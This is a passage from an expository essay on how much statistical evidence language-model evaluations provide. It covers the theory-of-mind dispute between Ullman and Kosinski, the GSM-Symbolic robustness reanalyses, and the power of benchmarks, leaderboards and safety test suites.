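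The revision confirmed much of Ullman's criticism of GPT-3.5, which often predicted a false belief whether or not the story gave a reason for one. For GPT-4, the evidence favoured Kosinski, though less precisely than he reports. His 95% interval of 66% to 84% would be right for 80 independent results, but GPT-4 solved 30 of 40 tasks, which gives a Wilson interval of 60% to 86%. He also found that GPT-4 did better on contents tasks than on transfer tasks (90% against 60%, p = 0.01), but with 20 tasks of each kind the same test gives p = 0.07.

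### Would an able agent be misled?

People have theory of mind and still make mistakes on tests of it. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) reports that human participants in an earlier study also did rather badly on the transparent-container story. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can induce beliefs through planning and action. People succeeded in only about 55% of 440 trials on its false-belief tasks.

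The premise is more defensible if "would not" becomes "would rarely", but the argument then becomes probabilistic. Suppose that agents with theory of mind get 5% of the altered stories wrong and agents without it get 60% wrong. One failure multiplies the odds that the ability is missing by 0.60/0.05, or 12. One success multiplies them by 0.40/0.95, or 0.42, so about three successes cancel one failure. If agents with theory of mind instead get 45% wrong, one failure multiplies the odds by only 1.3.

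In Ullman's multiplication example, memorised answers would explain success on the 100 easy products as well as real multiplication would, so those successes don't favour either explanation and can't offset the failure. The same is true of success on classic false-belief stories, which are common in training data. Success on Kosinski's controls is more informative, because a model that repeats the usual answer gets the item wrong. Even the failure on 213 × 261 may not show an inability to multiply, since many people who know how to multiply would get it wrong in their heads.

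### Did a trivial change mislead the model?

Ullman's alterations, unlike paraphrases, change the correct answer. When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 went wrong by ignoring that detail. Scoring such a test depends on the correct answer being clear, and some of the answers in the key are debatable. In one story, John returns to a room where the cat is now on the box, and the model has to complete "John will look for the cat on the". If John can see the cat, he has no need to look for it, so a reader could take the sentence to mean that he hasn't seen it yet. Ullman did try versions in which John looks carefully around the room, and errors persisted in those with transparent containers.

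Random answers are a smaller problem here. Ullman recorded the probability of each completion, and in 14 of the 15 errors the wrong answer had a probability of at least 63%. The remaining error was close to a tie, at 54% to 43%. The single correct answer was fragile, since an earlier version of the paper reported it as an error, apparently because of an accidental double space in the prompt.

Ullman's eight altered stories can't give a failure rate, because by his own account he does not describe every case he tried. If a tester tried 80 alterations on a model that fails 10% of them, the model would fail about eight, and a paper that printed only those eight would be accurate but would suggest that the model always fails. There is no evidence that Ullman left out successes. Kosinski also objects that Ullman picked two of the 40 tasks, and that seeing a few white swans doesn't show whether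 black swans exist or how common they are.

Later work measured how often models fail when the container is transparent. Pi and colleagues cite a systematic test by Shapira and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each correct only 18.8% of the time. For this alteration, at least, Ullman's example was representative, and GPT-4, the stronger model, failed too.

### Other reasons for the same failure

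A model may fail a test item for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested. Kosinski recalls an intelligence-test item that poor children failed because they didn't know what a regatta was. He suggests that GPT-3.5 may have failed for a similar reason, because it didn't understand transparency.

Pi and colleagues tested this kind of explanation by adding one missing inference at a time to 14 transparent-container stories. They sampled 20 answers to each version of each story. Replacing "transparent" with "see-through" made no significant difference, which counts against Kosinski's suggestion but doesn't rule it out.

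| Addition to the story | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| She looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

GPT-4 could apparently use the character's knowledge once the story stated it, but often failed to infer that someone who looks into a clear container knows what it holds. GPT-3.5 reached only 54% with the same help. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 does more than match patterns, but they also write that the missing inference is arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. Their experiment shows where the failure occurs much more precisely than Ullman's did, but it does not settle whether to call it a failure of theory of mind.

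Excessive caution can also look like inability. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, published in 2024, compared models with 1,907 people on a broad set of tests. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false-belief tests but struggled to recognise faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without knowing it. Follow-up tests showed that GPT-4 struggled because it was reluctant to commit to a conclusion, not because it failed to make the inference. Llama 2 outperformed people on the faux pas test, but its success was illusory, possibly due to a bias towards assuming that people are ignorant.

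### What newer models do

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories for seven of Ullman's eight kinds of alteration, with two questions for each. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini. When Claude reasoned before answering, it got full marks on ten of the 14 questions and none on the other four, which involved transparent containers or objects placed on a container instead of in it. No model got full marks on any of those four. De Haan and colleagues doubt that these alterations are trivial, because solving them may require picturing the scene. In one reasoning summary, Claude called the story a classic false-belief task and gave the standard answer.

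The paper also reports that Claude did significantly better with reasoning than without it. Reasoning raised its mark on six questions and lowered it on none, which gives p = 0.031 in a sign test. But the six questions cover only four kinds of alteration, and counting each kind once gives four improvements out of four, or p = 0.125. Fourteen questions can show that current models pass most of these tests, but they are weak evidence of a difference between two settings.

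Larger tests also show a mixture of progress and remaining failures. In a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 was nearly perfect on 54 versions of a false-belief story, with five trials of each, while GPT-4o's results varied widely. Because the versions mostly swap names, colours and objects, the result is little evidence about other kinds of story. GPT-5 also succeeded in about 80% of the 440 trials in which people managed 55%, while the other models in that comparison ranged from 0% to 48%. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study of 41 open-weight models in which larger models were more sensitive to what characters know.

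Models still trail people on FANToM, a test of who knows what in conversations that participants join and leave. It contains 870 sets of questions, and the LessWrong post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reran 174 of them. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% on a measure that requires every answer in a set to be correct. People had scored 87.5%, and GPT-4 scored 12.3% in 2023. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5 is about 60% to 74%, so the choice of sets is unlikely to explain its whole gap with people. However, the rerun used a language model as grader, unlike the original study, and at least one answer in the key is debatable. In that case, a character greets Nina as Elena, and the model was marked wrong for inferring that he believes Nina knows what Elena heard.

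The October 2026 edition of the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* reaches the compatible conclusion that frontier models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, but that simple changes to the format still cause failures. The failures Ullman reported remain good evidence about GPT-3.5 but are poor evidence about GPT-5, which passes most of the same kinds of test.

A pass doesn't settle whether a model has the ability either. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) reply to Kosinski that success on isolated tasks is not enough, and call for cumulative evidence of several kinds. They suggest that a model that predicts a false belief about a transparent container was probably trained on such tasks. Pi and colleagues' results weaken this inference, because a missing reasoning step can cause the same error.

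Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, looked inside two open models and found components that track a mismatch between a representation and the current state of the world. The same pattern appeared for outdated photographs, which involve no one's beliefs. This mechanism could count as theory of mind if the term is defined by correct predictions, but not if it requires specialised reasoning about minds.

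### When a few items are enough

Very large effects can be detected with few items. If an alteration breaks 38% of items and fixes none, an exact McNemar test on 20 items will detect the effect 83% of the time. If the evaluator chose those 20 without knowing which ones the model would fail, demanding hundreds of items before believing such a result would waste money.

Another defence of small samples comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. Researchers often test only a few people, for thousands of trials each. They treat each person as a separate experiment, measure the effect precisely, and check whether it recurs in the next person. This works well when the effect is large in everyone and people differ little.

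Pi and colleagues use a similar design, with stories in place of people. They report that GPT-4 improved on 13 of 14 stories when the text stated that the character recognised the contents, but they count one story that GPT-4 already always got right. Excluding that story, it improved on 12 of 13, which gives p = 0.003 in a sign test. This is strong evidence from few items, but only for a narrow claim about transparent-container stories. The paper's much more extreme test statistics come from a statistical model that lets stories differ in difficulty but not in how much the added statement helps, so they probably overstate the evidence about new stories.

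Wang points out that nobody would object to a sample size of one if a model solved an important open problem. Luck and guessing can't plausibly explain such a success, but a single failure on an easy question can have many ordinary causes.

Wang does not think this justifies small benchmarks. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, a success carries 6.6 bits of information, but a failure carries only about 0.015 bits and happens 99% of the time. The average is 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for a question the model has an even chance of solving. A benchmark of such problems will therefore usually produce only failures, which provide almost no information. If models solve its problems regularly, each success is less surprising, and the usual sample size requirements apply again.

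Researchers could learn more from each item in a small, hard evaluation. Wang compares such evaluations to job interviews, where the interviewer learns from how a candidate solves a problem and whether the answer seems memorised. A benchmark that records only right or wrong loses this information. De Haan and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found one applying a stock answer to an altered story, which the score alone would not have revealed. They caution that written reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

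## The dispute over the GSM-Symbolic benchmark

One of the best-known robustness findings, on school mathematics, also relies on inferring a missing ability from failed items. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested 25 language models on altered versions of 100 word problems. Most models scored lower than on the originals, and the paper suggests that they imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning. Two later analyses found much weaker evidence of a drop in any particular model. Much of the disagreement is about how much evidence 5,000 altered problems can provide when they come from only 100 originals.

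### The original study

The problems come from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems with a test set of 1,319. Because the problems are public, models may have seen them in training. Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, picked 100 at random and turned each into a template with slots for names and numbers. In one problem, Sophie's nephew has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a tube of bouncy balls brings his total to 62 toys. The model has to work out how many balls were in the tube, which is 14. The template changes the name, the relative and all the numbers.

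They generated 50 variants of each template and arranged them into 50 sets of 100, with one variant of every template in each set. A few results show the range:

| Model | Original 100 | Average of 50 sets | Standard deviation between sets | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-instruct v0.1 | 42 | 30.5 | 3.5 | 11.5 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87 | 79.1 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
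| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 94.5 | 1.6 | −1.5 |

The median drop across the 25 models was 5.9 points, and 22 of them scored lower on the variants. The paper says that every model's score dropped, but its chart uses the full GSM8K test as the baseline and leaves out three models. One of the three, Llama3-8B, scored 18.8 points higher on the variants. The full test is a less noisy baseline, but most of its questions have no counterpart among the variants, so the comparison is no longer paired.

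As evidence that the drops were real, the paper reports that the original score was more than one standard deviation from the average of the 50 sets for 21 of 25 models. In its table, 20 of these models scored higher on the originals and one, Llama3-8B, scored lower. This criterion is lenient, because a normally distributed score falls more than one standard deviation from its mean 32% of the time. About eight of 25 models would therefore meet it even if the originals were no easier than the variants.

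Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed names and numbers separately. Five of the six models they show were slightly more accurate with new names than on the original questions. Apple wrote in its summary of the paper that all models declined when only the numbers changed, but in the paper's figure Phi-3-medium stayed at 89% and Llama3-8B-instruct rose from 74% to 75.5%. Changing both together lowered Phi-3-medium to 82.5%, a drop that would not be expected from the results of either change alone.

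A separate test, GSM-NoOp, added a clause that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Compared with the full GSM8K test, drops in accuracy ranged from 17.5 points for o1-preview to 65.7 for Phi-3-mini.

### How much variation chance produces

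Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) criticised the analysis in a blog post, which also appeared in ICLR Blogposts as *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. They first addressed the variation between the 50 sets, which the GSM-Symbolic paper treats as surprising. If a model has the same chance of solving every question, the number it solves follows a binomial distribution. At Gemma2-9B's accuracy of 79.1%, scores on sets of 100 questions would then have a standard deviation of 4.1 points, more than the 3.0 points observed. The gap of over 12 points between the model's best and worst sets is also unsurprising, because 50 scores with a standard deviation of 3.0 points typically span about 13 points.

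The actual spread is smaller than the binomial one because templates differ in difficulty, as in the fixed benchmarks that Ye analysed.

Ivanova and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the harder versions of the benchmark, which have one or two extra clauses. Scores were lower and more variable, and the GSM-Symbolic paper took the extra variability as a sign that pattern matching was becoming harder. But binomial variation is greatest at 50% accuracy, so scores falling toward 50% would become more variable anyway. This explains only part of the increase. With two extra clauses, Gemma2-9B's accuracy was 41.8% and its standard deviation was 6.0 points, while independent answers to 100 questions would give at most 4.9. Either the sets differed in some other way or they contained fewer than 100 questions.

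To assess the drops, they put a 95% Wilson interval around each original score. Gemma2-9B scored 87 out of 100, which gives an interval of 79.0% to 92.2%. Its average of 79.1% on the variants falls just inside that interval. They also ran Fisher's exact test, which compares two separate groups of results, on each model. Three models did significantly worse on the variants, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference.

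These tests treat the originals and variants as unrelated questions, although each variant shares a template with an original. Because they ignore this pairing, they will miss some real drops. Two of the four significant results also look unreliable. The paper's table lists the same variant average and standard deviation for Gemma-7B and its instruction-tuned version, and likewise for Llama3-8B, although the original scores differ within each pair. Most likely, somebody copied the instruction-tuned results into both rows. If so, Gemma-7B's 24-point drop and Llama3-8B's 14-point gain are clerical errors.

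Ivanova and colleagues also tested whether models as a group did worse. They used the largest recent model from each of seven families, to avoid counting closely related models separately, and then repeated the test with the smallest versions. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and compares the ranks of the drops with those of the gains. The two-sided p-values were 0.047 and 0.078. They describe this as weak evidence of a decline, and note that a decline would not by itself show a lack of reasoning.

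### Why 5,000 variants do not repair a baseline of 100

Gemma2-9B's average over 50 sets is precise. With a standard deviation of 3.0 points between sets, its standard error is 3.0/√50, or 0.4 points. But the original score comes from one set of 100, with one question per template. If the originals are no different in kind from the variants, that score has the same 3.0 points of noise as any other single set. The standard error of the drop is therefore

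√(3.0² + 0.4²) = 3.0 points.

With only one set of variants it would be 4.2 points, so the other 49 sets help, but even unlimited variants would remove only the 0.4. Detecting a drop of 5.9 points with 80% power at this level of noise requires about 200 templates, each with its original question.

Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test, which treats the original score as an exact value. Under this test, Gemma2-9B's 7.9-point drop is divided by 0.4, which gives about 19 standard errors, when the correct figure is 2.6. By the same test, o1-mini's 1.5-point gain on the variants is significant, with a p-value below 0.001. One more correct answer on the original questions would have raised o1-mini's baseline by a full point.

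Dividing each drop in the paper's table by a standard error calculated this way gives a significant drop for eight models and a significant gain for one. These nine results include the suspect ones for Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B, and two versions of Gemma2-9B have identical entries. Even so, the evidence is somewhat stronger than Fisher's test suggests, though far weaker than the t-test suggests.

### A reanalysis that resamples templates

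Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the open-weight models, which gave them each model's result on every question. They fitted a separate mixed-effects model to each language model's results, allowing difficulty to vary by template. They then resampled whole templates 2,000 times and refitted the mixed-effects model each time, so that 51 versions of one problem were not treated as 51 independent results.

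Accuracy was lower on the variants for 19 of the 20 models, with a median drop of 5.8 points, almost the same as in the original study. The drop was significant for eight models. After Holm's correction for testing 20 models, it remained significant only for Microsoft's small phi-2, whose accuracy fell from 60% to 39.7%.

Results for individual models often differed from those in the original study. Gemma-7B dropped by 0.3 points instead of 24.4, and Llama3-8B lost 7.6 points instead of gaining 13.6. Długosz and colleagues suggest that the model files may have changed since then, or that small details of the prompts differed. For these two models, the copied rows in the original table are a simpler explanation.

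The first analysis found significant effects for ten language models. It fitted the mixed-effects model once to each language model's results and assumed that the estimated effect was normally distributed. Some fits failed to converge, so their estimates were unreliable, and reviewers asked for further checks. With resampling, the effects for gemma-2-2b and Llama-3-8B-Instruct were no longer significant. The original fit for gemma-2-2b had failed. The one for Llama-3-8B-Instruct had converged without a warning, but its p-value under resampling was 0.078.

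Resampling whole templates also allows for changes that affect some templates more than others, which this mixed-effects model leaves out. However, only 1,207 of the 2,000 fits for gemma-2-2b converged, and the analysis discards the rest.

### Larger numbers

The variants may also be harder than the originals. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the template for the question about Sophie's toys picks a total between 100 and 500 and an answer between 85 and 200, while the original values were 62 and 14. The template therefore cannot produce the original question.

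To estimate how much this matters, they tested two models on plain additions and modelled how accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer. They then calculated each model's chance of getting all three sums in the toy problem right, both with the published ranges and with smaller ones that include the original values. The smaller ranges raised this chance from 82.1% to 86.6% for Phi-3.5-mini, but only from 98.2% to 99.0% for Llama3-8B-instruct. The Phi estimate probably exaggerates arithmetic errors, since it implies that the model gets three small sums right 86.6% of the time, yet Phi-3.5-mini solved 88% of the original problems.

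Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought it unlikely. They checked the equations in Gemma2-9B's written solutions and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. But small error rates add up over several steps. If a solution takes four equations and any error makes the final answer wrong, the difference would lower accuracy by about 2.3 points of the model's total 7.9-point drop.

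Długosz and colleagues measured the shift toward larger numbers across the whole benchmark. For each possible value, they compared the share of numbers below it in the original questions and in the variants, and the largest gap was 12 percentage points. To control for number size, they scored each question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers, so each extra digit adds about one. Sophie's original problem scores 5.1, while a variant with 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and 238 toys scores 7.4.

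The table shows what happened to the eight significant drops. An odds ratio of 0.50 means that the odds of a correct answer are half as high on a variant as on the original from the same template.

| Model | Drop in points | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, controlling for number size | p-value after control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 20.3 | 0.23 | 0.31 | below 0.001 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 8.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
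| gemma-7b-it | 8.2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| gemma-2-9b | 7.9 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.013 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 7.6 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.6 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.013 |
| gemma-2b | 7.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.081 |
| Mathstral-7B | 6.9 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.046 |

After controlling for number size, four of the eight drops are no longer significant, and Długosz and colleagues conclude that number size accounts for the significance in half of the cases. But a drop can lose significance without disappearing. For gemma-2b, the p-value rose above 0.05 although the odds ratio moved only from 0.42 to 0.49. Measured in log-odds, the control removed between a fifth and a half of the effect in five models and hardly changed it in the other three. Larger numbers therefore seem to explain part of the decline, but 100 original questions are too few to show exactly how much.

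The results for phi-2 also suggest that arithmetic errors contributed to its lower accuracy on the variants. When the model wrote a short Python program and a computer did the calculation, its accuracy on the variants rose from 39.7% to 66.6%, while its accuracy on the originals rose only from 60% to 63%. It could apparently set up many of the altered problems that it had got wrong. Some of its failures may not have been mathematical, because it left many questions blank with the original prompt.

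### What the other twelve models show

The nonsignificant results for 12 of the 20 models in the reanalysis do not show that those models are robust. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 7.1 points and Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 lost 6.7, about as much as some models whose declines were significant. The interval for the odds ratio of the largest model, gemma-2-27b-it, runs from 0.14 to 1.81, which is consistent with either a serious decline or an improvement. Długosz and colleagues ran no equivalence tests, and few of the 12 models would have passed one with a margin of 5 points.

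The p-values imply standard errors of roughly 3 to 4 points for the drops. With a standard error of 3.5 points, a test has about a 39% chance of detecting a true drop of 5.9 points. If all 20 models had a true drop of that size, about eight should reach significance, and eight did. This count is compatible with a moderate drop in every model, but also with larger drops in some and none in others, and 100 templates are too few to distinguish these possibilities.

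### Whether agreement between models is evidence

A drop in 19 of 20 models looks convincing even if few of the drops are individually significant. If each model were an independent test and the variants were no harder than the originals, the chance of at least 19 results going the same way would be about 1 in 25,000.

But the models all answered the same 100 original questions. If these happen to be slightly easier than typical variants of their templates, most models will do better on them, and testing another 20 models will give the same result. Choosing one model from each family, as Ivanova and colleagues did, makes the models less similar, but they still answer the same questions.

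If the noise in any two models' drops has a correlation of r, the design effect from the section on clusters implies that 20 models provide roughly as much information about the average drop as 20/(1 + 19r) independent ones. In the reanalysis, the average drop was 5.3 points, and each model's drop had a standard error of about 3.5 points.

| Correlation between models | Equivalent independent models | Standard error of the average drop | Average drop in standard errors |
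|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The paper does not report this correlation, but it could be calculated from the saved answers. If it is moderate, the agreement among models is still fair evidence that the variants are harder for these models than the originals. The agreement doesn't show why, because memorised originals and larger numbers would each lower every model's score on the variants relative to the originals.

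### The reply from Mirzadeh and colleagues

In a revised version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues, but they reject those assumptions. In their view, solving a problem that one truly understands is not a matter of probability. They argue that a true reasoner would get the same result on every renamed version of a problem as on the original, so its score would be the same on every set, and any variation in a model's score would count against the model. They allow that people make occasional slips, but believe that these are very rare on grade-school problems. They also say they should have stated their assumptions more clearly.

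This reply changes the claim from a drop in accuracy to inconsistency between versions of the same problem. The 5,000 variants are well suited to testing for inconsistency, because an evaluator can compare them with each other and the small baseline no longer matters. In the reanalysis, gemma-2-27b-it got the same result, right or wrong, on all 51 versions in 56% of templates, while gemma-7b did so in only 10%. Gemma-7b is therefore plainly inconsistent, whatever its average drop in accuracy.

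A solver who makes occasional mistakes would often fail a standard of perfect consistency. One who slips on 2% of questions would get all 51 versions of a problem right only 36% of the time. If a solver slipped on 5% of questions, its scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 1.9 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's scores therefore vary about as much as occasional mistakes would cause, and such mistakes are compatible with understanding the problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test any pupils to see how consistent people are.

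### Irrelevant clauses and newer models

The drops from irrelevant clauses are too large for these statistical objections to matter. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp than on the original questions, and they consider this the paper's most interesting result. How to interpret it depends on whether the added clauses really are irrelevant.

Some of the published examples are arguably ambiguous. In one, the model must calculate how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins if the buyer plans to give some of each away. The donation doesn't affect the answer in the key, but a reader could reasonably wonder why the question mentions it. Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave models eight solved variants of the same problem, without the extra clause, as examples. This hardly helped Phi-3-medium or Llama3-8B-instruct, but it raised the accuracy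 of the much weaker Gemma-2B from 4.7% to 48.3%. A model that simply copied the examples would leave out the new clause, so the stronger models may have failed because they took it into account.

A rerun in March 2026 tested this explanation with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, then a frontier model. It used 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, ten from each template, with intervals calculated by resampling templates. Because Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, Opus 4.6 wrote new distracting clauses, 945 of which were usable. With all of them included, accuracy fell by about as much as in the original study.

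GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, and accepted only 117. For example, it rejected a remark that a shop had charged a different price last month, because a solver might think either price applied. On the questions with accepted clauses, the three models' scores dropped by at most 2 points, and none of the drops was significant.

A sample of 117 questions is large enough to rule out a drop anywhere near GPT-4o's original 32 points. It could easily miss a drop of 3 or 4 points, since even at a flip rate of 5% the minimum detectable effect is about 6 points. The selection of the questions is a bigger concern. Opus 4.6 also judged the clauses and accepted 36% of them, while GPT-5.5 accepted 12%, so the boundary between irrelevant and ambiguous is unclear. Language models may also call a clause ambiguous for the same reason that it misleads them, in which case the filter would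 remove the questions that reveal a weakness. Human judges could check this, but only releasing the original clauses would show how many of Apple's questions were ambiguous.

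## How often published findings rest on too few cases

The GSM-Symbolic study used 100 original problems, too few to confirm most of the drops it reported for individual models. No one seems to have measured how common this problem is by calculating the power of each paper in a representative sample of robustness papers. The closest evidence comes from a 2020 audit of language research, surveys of statistical practice, and recent reanalyses of model rankings.

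### An audit of language research

In 2020, Card and colleagues estimated the power of published comparisons on GLUE, then a standard benchmark of language-understanding tasks. They collected 119 accuracy comparisons and 57 claims of improvement from 14 papers. They also used the individual predictions of ten strong models to estimate how often two models agree on an item. From these data and estimates, they calculated the smallest improvement over the best existing model that each test set could detect with 80% power.

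| Test set | Items | Smallest detectable improvement | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest sets, the average claimed improvement was well below what a test could reliably detect. The best model already scored 94.5% on WNLI, so a new one would have needed an almost perfect score for its improvement to be reliably detectable. MRPC and SST-2 are large by the standards of robustness tests, but researchers used them to look for improvements of about 0.6 points. On MRPC, a test would detect a true improvement of that size only about one time in five.

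Card and colleagues also examined improvements claimed in earlier papers. They estimated that only 46% of these comparisons had adequate power and that about 51% would have been significant. Both figures are predictions from a regression, because most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set. They fitted the regression to published improvements, which low power tends to inflate, so the 46% may be too high.

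The same audit covered studies in which people rate a model's text. At EMNLP 2019, a leading conference on language technology, 41 papers used such ratings in 117 comparisons between a new model and the best older one. Of these comparisons, 69% used 100 items or fewer. The most common design had 100 items and three raters. In simulations with typical variation between raters, this design had adequate power only for differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The estimates of that variation came from a few large datasets, because papers rarely reported it.

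Among the human evaluations, Card and colleagues found a slight tendency for smaller studies to show larger effects, but it was not significant (p = 0.32). Such a tendency would be expected if small studies were published only when their results were striking.

### Papers without a significance test

Later surveys checked whether researchers ran a statistical test at all, which is easier to establish than power. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) screened 46,114 articles from six major venues and reviewed 445 on benchmarks in detail. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to the summary in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). In 27% of the benchmarks, the developers chose at least some items for convenience, which makes it harder to argue that the items represent a wider population.

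*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021) examined 769 machine translation papers and described significance testing as disappearing from the field. At its peak in 2011, only 65% of papers tested whether a difference in scores was significant.

These figures measure how often researchers tested for chance, not how often chance could explain their findings. A paper that reports no significance test may still have plenty of items. Card and colleagues estimated that a typical translation test set of 2,000 sentences gives about 75% power to detect a difference of one point in BLEU, the usual translation score, so many untested differences of several points were probably real. A paper can also report a significance test on only 50 items, which had little chance of detecting a real difference.

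Replication is a more direct check. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) retested prompting techniques that earlier work credited with improving reasoning, such as telling the model to think step by step or adding an emotional appeal. It found few significant differences. This casts doubt on how widely the techniques work, but it doesn't show that the original findings were false positives. The replication used newer models, some of which reason step by step without being told to, and low power can also produce a nonsignificant result.

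### Close ranks on leaderboards

Leaderboards, which rank models by benchmark score, are useful to reanalyze because their item-by-item results are often public. In 11 of Kotawala's 40 comparisons between open models, the benchmark had too few items to detect the observed gap with 80% power. These unresolved gaps included all seven gaps of up to 2 points and four of the ten between 2 and 5 points, but none of the 23 larger gaps. Chance could explain fewer than 11 of these rankings, because some unresolved gaps would still be statistically significant in an ordinary test.

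On the MMLU-Pro leaderboard, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were unresolved when questions were treated as independent, and six were unresolved when subjects were treated as clusters. The models ranked fourth and fifth differed by 6.6 points. Detecting that gap would take 432 questions if they were independent, but 13,621 with clustering, because much of the gap came from a few subjects. The benchmark has only 12,032. The number of unresolved gaps also depends on how the analyst defines a cluster. It was five with the subjects split in half, and all nine with questions grouped by difficulty.

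*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper on software for such analyses, compares the MMLU scores of nine models from Meta's report on Llama 3. Three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant after a correction for all 36 possible pairs. Only the overall scores were public, so Chandrahas reconstructed each model's results from its total and used an unpaired test. He describes three as an upper bound on the number of non-significant gaps.

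The true count is probably zero. Before the correction, the three gaps have p-values of about 0.017, 0.025 and 0.029 even in an unpaired test. If two models' results on the same questions had a correlation of just 0.1, all three gaps would be significant in a paired test after the same correction. The lowest correlation among Kotawala's nine MMLU-Pro pairs was 0.45. Clustering could weaken the result again. Chandrahas also notes that the scores may come from different evaluation procedures, a problem no significance test can correct.

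Smaller test sets leave more model rankings uncertain. Mandujano Reyes compared six models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions and found significant differences in 5 of 15 pairs, or 3 after correcting for multiple comparisons. He deliberately chose models with similar scores, and the best and worst were 5.3 points apart.

### Why rankings are only indirect evidence

These reanalyses concern gaps between models, and perturbation effects may be easier to detect. Models ranked next to each other on a leaderboard have close scores by definition, and every new entry narrows the gaps. Perturbation effects are not limited in this way. In the study by Bedi and colleagues, altering the medical questions lowered scores by 9 to 38 points.

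A model's answers to two versions of a question should also agree more often than two different models' answers do. For *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), a study of how well models judge their own confidence, the author reran GLM-5 after three months on the same 598 multiple-choice questions, and 98.5% of the results matched. The number of errors rose from 35 to 38, which implies that about six answers went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. If a harmless perturbation changed as few results, a test set of this size could reveal a two-point drop in accuracy.

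On the other hand, many perturbation studies have only one or two hundred items, which can outweigh the benefit of tighter pairing.

Unstable rankings are also poor evidence that models are fragile. *perturber* cites a finding by Romanou and colleagues that a single perturbation reversed the order of two models in 63% of cases. Two equally accurate models would swap places in about half of all reruns, so the 63% is hard to interpret without knowing how close the models were in accuracy.

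### Rare failures and repeated questions

Safety tests can have too few cases even with hundreds of prompts, because the failures they measure are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculated the power of eight test suites to detect that a model's rate of harmful answers had halved. With a starting rate of 1%, power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest (250 prompts) to 59.3% for SafetyBench (2,100 prompts), and was 18.7% for HarmBench (400 prompts). On HarmBench, the original model would give about four harmful answers and the improved one about two, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

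Reaching 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts for each model in a one-sided test, or 4,700 in a two-sided one. With a starting rate of 8%, half of the suites had enough prompts. According to the paper, a suite too small to compare two models may still be large enough to set an upper bound on one model's failure rate. If a model gives no harmful answers to HarmBench's 400 prompts, the upper 95% bound on its failure rate is about 0.75%.

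A similar problem affects studies that repeat each question only a few times. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) reviews research on which brands language models recommend. Three earlier studies asked each question five times. For comparisons of answers to a single question, five repeats gave only 15% to 19% power to detect effects that the paper classes as large. In another dataset, reaching 80% power took 15 to 25 repeats. The paper cautions that these calculations do not test the published findings themselves. It also found that five repeats were enough to measure the average number of brands reliably in one of the studies.

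### Six studies recalculated

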